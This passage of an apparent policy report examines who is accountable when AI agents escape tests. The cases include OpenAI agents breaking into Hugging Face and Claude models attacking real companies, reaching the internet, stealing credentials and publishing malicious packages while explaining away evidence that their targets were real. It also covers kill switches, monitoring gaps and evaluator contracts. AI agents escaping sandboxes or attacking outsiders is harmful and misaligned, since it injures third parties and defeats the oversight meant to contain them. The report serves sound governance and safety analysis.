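OpenAI considers its research code a poor place for critical protections because many teams write it and change it often. The software that runs the models is more uniform and fewer people work on it, so the company put the switch there. Researchers still design and run their own experiments, but a central unit can cut off any experiment without relying on that experiment's own code. In the terms used for the institute's cluster, this is a federated arrangement, in which the central unit can disconnect a group but does not do its work.

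Either a researcher or a monitoring system may order a halt, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. This resembles the practice on an aircraft carrier's deck, where the most junior sailor can suspend flights. A halt affects only one job, so a mistake does much less harm than stopping a whole cluster would. Giving so many people the right to stop a cluster would lead to frequent false stops. OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used the system or how many halts were mistaken, which would help to show whether staff feel free to use it. If there were no mistaken halts in a year, staff would probably be waiting too long.

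If Control Room fails, or an attacker disables it, every request for output is refused until it works again. OpenAI applied this rule to its most advanced research first and said it would extend it to the rest within days. The rule is a good one for research because an experiment can usually wait a few hours. OpenAI's customer products have their own systems for taking models down.

The rule makes all of the company's research depend on a single system, Control Room. The company's outages in 2024 showed that one central fault can stop hundreds of clusters and lock out the engineers needed to repair them. An outage of Control Room would be safer because the models would produce no output, but it would hold up hundreds of researchers, and some would ask to bypass the system. Whoever can grant such exceptions will have much the same power as the NASA managers who granted waivers, and should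 not be someone whose own experiment is late. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside the system, which might have found the version that staff overlooked until 29 July.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an instruction. In September, the run would have ended within about 16 minutes of the model's escape if a monitor had sent that instruction as soon as it flagged the problem. A faster switch would have saved almost no time if people had still taken two and a half hours to decide.

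Monitoring can lead to a halt only in the jobs it covers. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when METR's testing began in July. By late October OpenAI was monitoring every such run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work with somewhat less capable ones. The highest-priority alerts go to the security team and the team training the model. A halt sets back the training team far more than the security team, so both need to know in advance who decides if they disagree.

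### What other labs publish about who is in charge

Other labs have published more about who approves a model than about who may stop a test at night. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came closest to naming one accountable person. It created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to ensure that the company carried out the policy and who received staff reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough to proceed, then informed the board. The policy also committed the company to internal procedures for pausing training and handling security incidents.

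Google DeepMind relied more on committees. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sent plans for dealing with a dangerous capability to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. A committee of experts may judge a plan better than one officer can, but it also makes it harder to tell afterwards who approved the plan. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, committed the company to stop developing a model if its risks were critical and Meta could not reduce them. That commitment depends on who judges whether the risk is critical, and on whether that person also wants the model finished. The companies may have reassigned these roles since 2025.

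These policies were mostly written for decisions that senior people can make over days or weeks. OpenAI had such a framework in June 2026, with an advisory group, leaders who made the decisions and a board committee that oversaw it, but the key decision fell to whoever was on call.

The labs' records can't yet show which structure works best. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their own models escaped from tests and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. OpenAI has had the most known incidents, about a dozen according to the Times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, blames very bad security and sloppy training at OpenAI in particular, though he does not think the other companies are much better. He may be right, but a lab that searched less would also have fewer incidents to report, and OpenAI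 has searched millions of records of its models' past behaviour. Outside researchers have also been looking for traces of its agents since July.

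## Who is accountable when AI companies share compute, evaluators or security work?

For several days in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same break-in without knowing it. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference and dates this contact to 16 July.)

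On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files that their own agents had stored on another company's site. They contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder, and its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies did not realise until then that they were looking for the same intruder.

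A director over both teams could have told them to compare their findings on the first day. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and possible victims don't usually search their own records for the attacker. Hugging Face may also have been wary of showing its evidence to a customer before it knew who was responsible. If Hugging Face's investigators already had the server's address on 17 July and had told OpenAI, OpenAI could have stopped its evaluation two days before the agents read secrets in its systems.

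### What the other companies answered for

The agents also used products from three other companies, each of which was responsible for a different part of what went wrong.

- JFrog wrote the software that supplied packages to OpenAI's research jobs, but OpenAI ran its own copy. JFrog had to fix the flaws in the code, and OpenAI had to decide whether the copy was safe to use. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and the agents then found others.
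- Modal rents out computing power. One of its customers had put an application online that anyone could use without logging in, and the agents took it over and worked from there. Modal confirmed that its own "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".
- A company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 stores software for its users. The agents found one user's leaked credentials and kept tools and stolen data in that user's account. OpenAI found no sign that they had harmed the company's own systems.

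Modal and Organization 1 could each truthfully say that their own systems had stayed secure, but that did not help Hugging Face. It was still clear who should answer for the whole incident, because the agents were OpenAI's and OpenAI accepted that. It would be much less clear if an agent's developer, its operator and the owner of the computers it ran on were three different companies.

### Renting computers from someone else

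Modal's reply follows what cloud companies call the shared responsibility model. In Amazon Web Services' version, the provider guards the buildings, maintains the hardware and keeps customers separate from one another, while the customer secures its own accounts, data and settings. The division depends on the service. For example, a customer who rents a bare machine has to update its operating system, but the provider does this for a managed database.

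This arrangement suits a shop that keeps its sales records in the cloud, because the shop and the provider both want to keep intruders out. It suits AI agents less well, because the customer's own agent may be the intruder. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, points out that most security systems protect an organisation from outsiders and sometimes from its own staff. Few tools protect outsiders from an organisation's AI agents.

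On 19 July, for example, OpenAI's agents took control of a cluster in the company's own account on a managed cloud service. Willison attributes this partly to accounts on the cluster that had more permissions than they needed. Customers are normally responsible for setting permissions, so the cloud provider could have met all its own responsibilities while agents on its machines attacked somebody else.

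In an ordinary cloud contract, the two sides divide the relevant powers roughly as follows.

| | Owner of the machines | AI company renting them |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Controls the buildings and hardware | Relies mainly on outside audits |
| Logs | Records network traffic and its own staff's access | Records what its models and jobs do |
| Shutdown | Can cut off a machine or a whole customer | Can stop one job or one model |
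| Notification | Warns customers about faults in its own part | Warns the owner when the contract requires it |

The owner of the compute may notice a flood of traffic to a third party's website without knowing that a model is causing it, while the AI company may read the model's reasoning without seeing the traffic. The website's operator has no contract with either of them and may not hear from either.

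It is hard for the public to find out how the largest compute deals assign accountability. In late 2025 OpenAI announced a $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services, and Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The companies disclosed the scale of each deal, but not who keeps which logs, who may stop a job that is attacking outsiders, or how quickly each side must warn the other. The contracts may cover these points, but the companies did not publish the contracts with the announcements.

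The right to stop a job is the most important of these terms, because the owner of the machines has little reason to use it. Suppose the owner sees suspicious traffic from a customer's job. Stopping the job by mistake would waste £100,000 of work, which the owner would have to refund. Letting a real attack continue would cause £900,000 of harm, but the owner would bear only £25,000 of that, in legal bills. If everyone's losses are counted, stopping the job is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds 10 per cent (100,000 / 1,000,000). An owner considering only its own losses would wait until the chance exceeded 80 per cent (100,000 / 125,000).

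A contract could narrow this gap by reducing the refund when the owner stops a job in good faith. To lower the owner's threshold to 10 per cent, the refund would have to fall to about £2,800. Few customers would agree to that, because they would bear nearly all the cost of a mistaken stop. They might more readily accept a list of warning signs that always justify a stop, or a phone line staffed at night and a deadline after which the owner may act alone.

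### Four break-ins from one company's tests

AI companies also share evaluators, the outside firms that build and run tests of their models. After OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found three cases by the next day. Its models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off and had broken into three organisations. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic later found a fourth case, which predated the other three.

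| Model | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Accidentally broke its intended target, tried eight times to end the task, then took over a third party's machine |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from a security company |
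| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real |

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Irregular built all four tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment gave them access. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about it. Apparently, nobody had been assigned to test the connection before each run.

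Anthropic acknowledged that both it and its contractor, Irregular, could have caught the mistake, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular attributed the clash of names to "human oversight" and promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers. These are the companies' own accounts of their conduct. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records beyond the period of the incidents.

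Some evidence already suggests that an outsider's involvement helps. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's September account, its staff came across that set in August while gathering records for METR, which led them to the fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

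Anthropic also revised its view of the cause. In July it saw the cases as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently taken everything they encountered to be part of an exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, because they had explained away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

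Who should answer for the harm depends on why the model attacked. If it attacked a real company because somebody left a connection open and told it that everything was simulated, the people who set up the test are mainly at fault. If it would have attacked even knowing the company was real, its developer has a problem that a better contractor could not have fixed. Anthropic's first explanation, that the test setup was at fault, was the more comfortable one for the team that trains its models, and the company deserves credit for withdrawing it. An investigator with no stake in the answer might have been slower to accept that explanation.

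### What Anthropic now requires of its testers

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should normally keep the test off the internet and verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task is possible, because agents tend to look for other routes when it isn't. The instructions should state which systems are out of bounds. If a monitor detects the model going out of bounds, it should alert a person and end the run.

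This is governance by contract, like the arrangement between CenturyLink and Intrado for emergency calls, but with measurement and a way to stop built in from the start. Anthropic can enforce it by withholding its models. It says it follows the same practices, which is just as necessary because before July it generally checked only a sample of evaluation records afterwards. However, the people a badly run test might harm are not parties to the contract and can't find out whether anyone is following it.

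### One evaluator, three rival customers

OpenAI and Meta also reported that their models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and attacked outsiders, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The three companies compete, and each has its own security staff, but they had hired the same evaluator. Irregular traced the cases it discussed to a single test scenario that several customers had used, so this was a common-cause failure, like the CrowdStrike outage.

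A shared evaluator can also be an advantage because it sees more runs than any one customer. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a lab that ran 5,000 simulations would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one incident, and three such labs would have a 78 per cent chance between them. An evaluator that reviewed all 15,000 simulations could therefore find a fault that appeared in only one lab's records and switch the test off for every customer.

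That works only if the evaluator looks and is free to tell its other customers. Irregular delayed its public account until all the customers concerned had made their own statements, which was considerate towards them but left outsiders waiting. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the account lacked dates and named owners for the promised improvements, so nobody outside could check them. Irregular had argued that the cases were not separate incidents because they had the same cause. Woodward replied that a shared cause does not make several incidents one, and he is right from the victims' point of view.

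It was also unclear whether anyone had told regulators or whether any victims would sue. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of a security company, warned in SC Media that AI companies could face criminal investigations if a victim filed a complaint. A lawsuit would at least force a court to divide the blame between the lab and its evaluator. But a victim that didn't detect the attack can't sue unless someone tells it about the attack, and the lab and evaluator, which are best able to do that, would be the defendants.

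### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed for the industry. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

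1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that repairs happen.

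This is a good design within one company because it separates the people who run the controls from those who check them, and gives the checkers a route to the board. It would probably have helped at OpenAI, where the leaders of incident response did not know what other staff had seen.

The third layer depends on terms that the accord leaves open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing. An auditor could have full access and freedom to publish, or neither, and these terms can make a large difference. For the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expected different terms in future. But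 when a company can veto reviews, readers of a published one can't know how many others it has blocked.

All four layers are also inside each company. Between companies, the signatories promised only to meet regularly and develop standards. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies rent computers to AI developers. Irregular, whose tests had caught out three of the six signatories, was not a party either. The regular meetings may therefore leave out some of the people who would have to implement a standard for rented computers or outside tests.

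The accord most resembles the voluntary standards that North American power companies had before 2005. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Provan and Kenis thought joint governance could work in groups as small as the accord's six members, but they also expected it to need widespread trust, and these companies compete for the same customers and staff. The accord has no counterpart to INPO's inspections, ratings and insurance premiums, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later.

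### Warnings between rivals

AI companies already had a body for exchanging warnings, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. The forum can help one lab warn another about a flaw in a common tool, but it can't order either of them to stop using it. Hugging Face did not sign the agreement, and a body made up of AI developers will always leave out most of the people their agents might attack.

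In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found one OpenAI model, o3, better aligned than its own models, and two others easier to misuse. Anthropic's favourable finding about a rival makes its unfavourable ones more believable. The exercise resembled INPO's inspections of nuclear plants by visiting engineers, but it covered only the models, not the computers, monitoring systems and on-call rotas around them. Neither company had to repeat the exercise or act on the results.

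In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported these to the American government and consulted it about what to publish and when. They also brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* adds that they restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and were speeding up safeguards against misuse of their models.

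The US government seems to have a say in AI companies' cryptography research, but not the final decision. According to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend this research. They appear to have carried on, arguing that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They may be right, since two labs finding weaknesses separately suggests that a third could too. But if a private company can decline such a request, the decision is the company's, and it is not obvious who could hold it accountable if the research leaked.

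This kind of cooperation is easiest when the companies' interests align. Both labs depend on secure cryptography, and neither would gain if its model publicly broke it. Their interests diverge when one has to admit a mistake. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

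### A joint investigator

METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of cases in which agents misbehave, and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations into the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would establish which models and safeguards were in use, whether the agents had deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour back to the models' training, for which they would need to run the models themselves and examine the training data.

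Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have granted such access before. They gave METR non-public information and the use of their most capable internal models for METR's May 2026 report. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The break-in at Hugging Face happened two months after the report, so pooled knowledge of the problem did not by itself prevent a serious case.

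METR's proposal is strongest for investigating why a model misbehaved. The July break-in also raised questions about people, such as who could have refused the restart and why two companies took days to compare evidence. Answering these questions requires access to staff, messages and contracts at more than one company. METR can get that access only if each company agrees, whereas European law required the inquiry into the Iberian blackout.

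Impartial leaders would also be harder to find for an AI panel than they were for that inquiry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had incidents, and almost anyone with experience of running models like theirs works for, has worked for, or sells services to one of them. A permanent, publicly funded staff would be more independent, but it would need time to learn the technology. It would also need salaries high enough to keep people from leaving for a lab.

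#### Secrecy and competition

A company's records of an attack contain working attack methods, stolen credentials and details of victims. Anthropic initially planned to release only one lightly redacted transcript from its first three cases, to protect the organisations involved. Irregular therefore wants companies to agree on rules for sharing such evidence before an incident. Investigators could see everything and publish a shorter account, as the FCC did with the 911 outage, but they would need a separate duty to warn anyone who could still be in danger.

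A joint body also raises the same competition problems as any group of rivals. Large labs might set a testing standard that only they can afford, or agree to develop more slowly, which could be good for safety but still break competition law. Anthropic said in August that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and that this would need government as well as industry. If a public authority makes the final decision on shared standards after hearing from smaller companies, the large ones have less chance to write rules that favour themselves.

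US President Donald Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, Hindustan Times reported, but he did not say who would sit on it or what it could do. In early December, AI companies met the government to discuss coordinated control of AI, according to ČT24. The committee would resemble Australia's Triple Zero custodian if it could demand records, but it would be another coordinator if it could only invite companies to explain themselves.

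### Should the computers be public?

Some proposals would remove the boundary between companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single international institution that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would support it together and forbid such work everywhere else. Under this global version of the single-owner arrangement, one body would control the machines, the monitoring and the power to shut systems down, and no rival could gain by cutting corners.

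An international institution that was the only permitted developer of advanced AI would also have the weaknesses of a single owner. Microsoft had full authority over its cloud, yet a customer discovered the 2023 intrusion. A sole developer would have no customer or competitor able to check its work on equal terms, and an intruder would need to break into only one place. Whoever controlled the institution would also control a technology that nobody else was allowed to build. Its member states would need a way to question its managers and replace them, and they could use it only after agreeing among themselves.

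A government could instead run computers only for the most dangerous tests. Labs would bring their models to a sealed public facility, much as they now send them to Irregular. The facility's operator would have no customers to lose by reporting a failure. Labs would keep their own training clusters, so the government would not decide who could develop AI. But they would all depend on the same facility, and one mistake in its network could release several companies' models, as one scenario did at Irregular.

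Public ownership does not prevent such mistakes. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose in this case. The Record contrasted the institute's account of what happened with Irregular's, noting that the institute named the models, gave the number of incidents and the times it detected them, and promised an independent review. The institute also said that it had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms involved.
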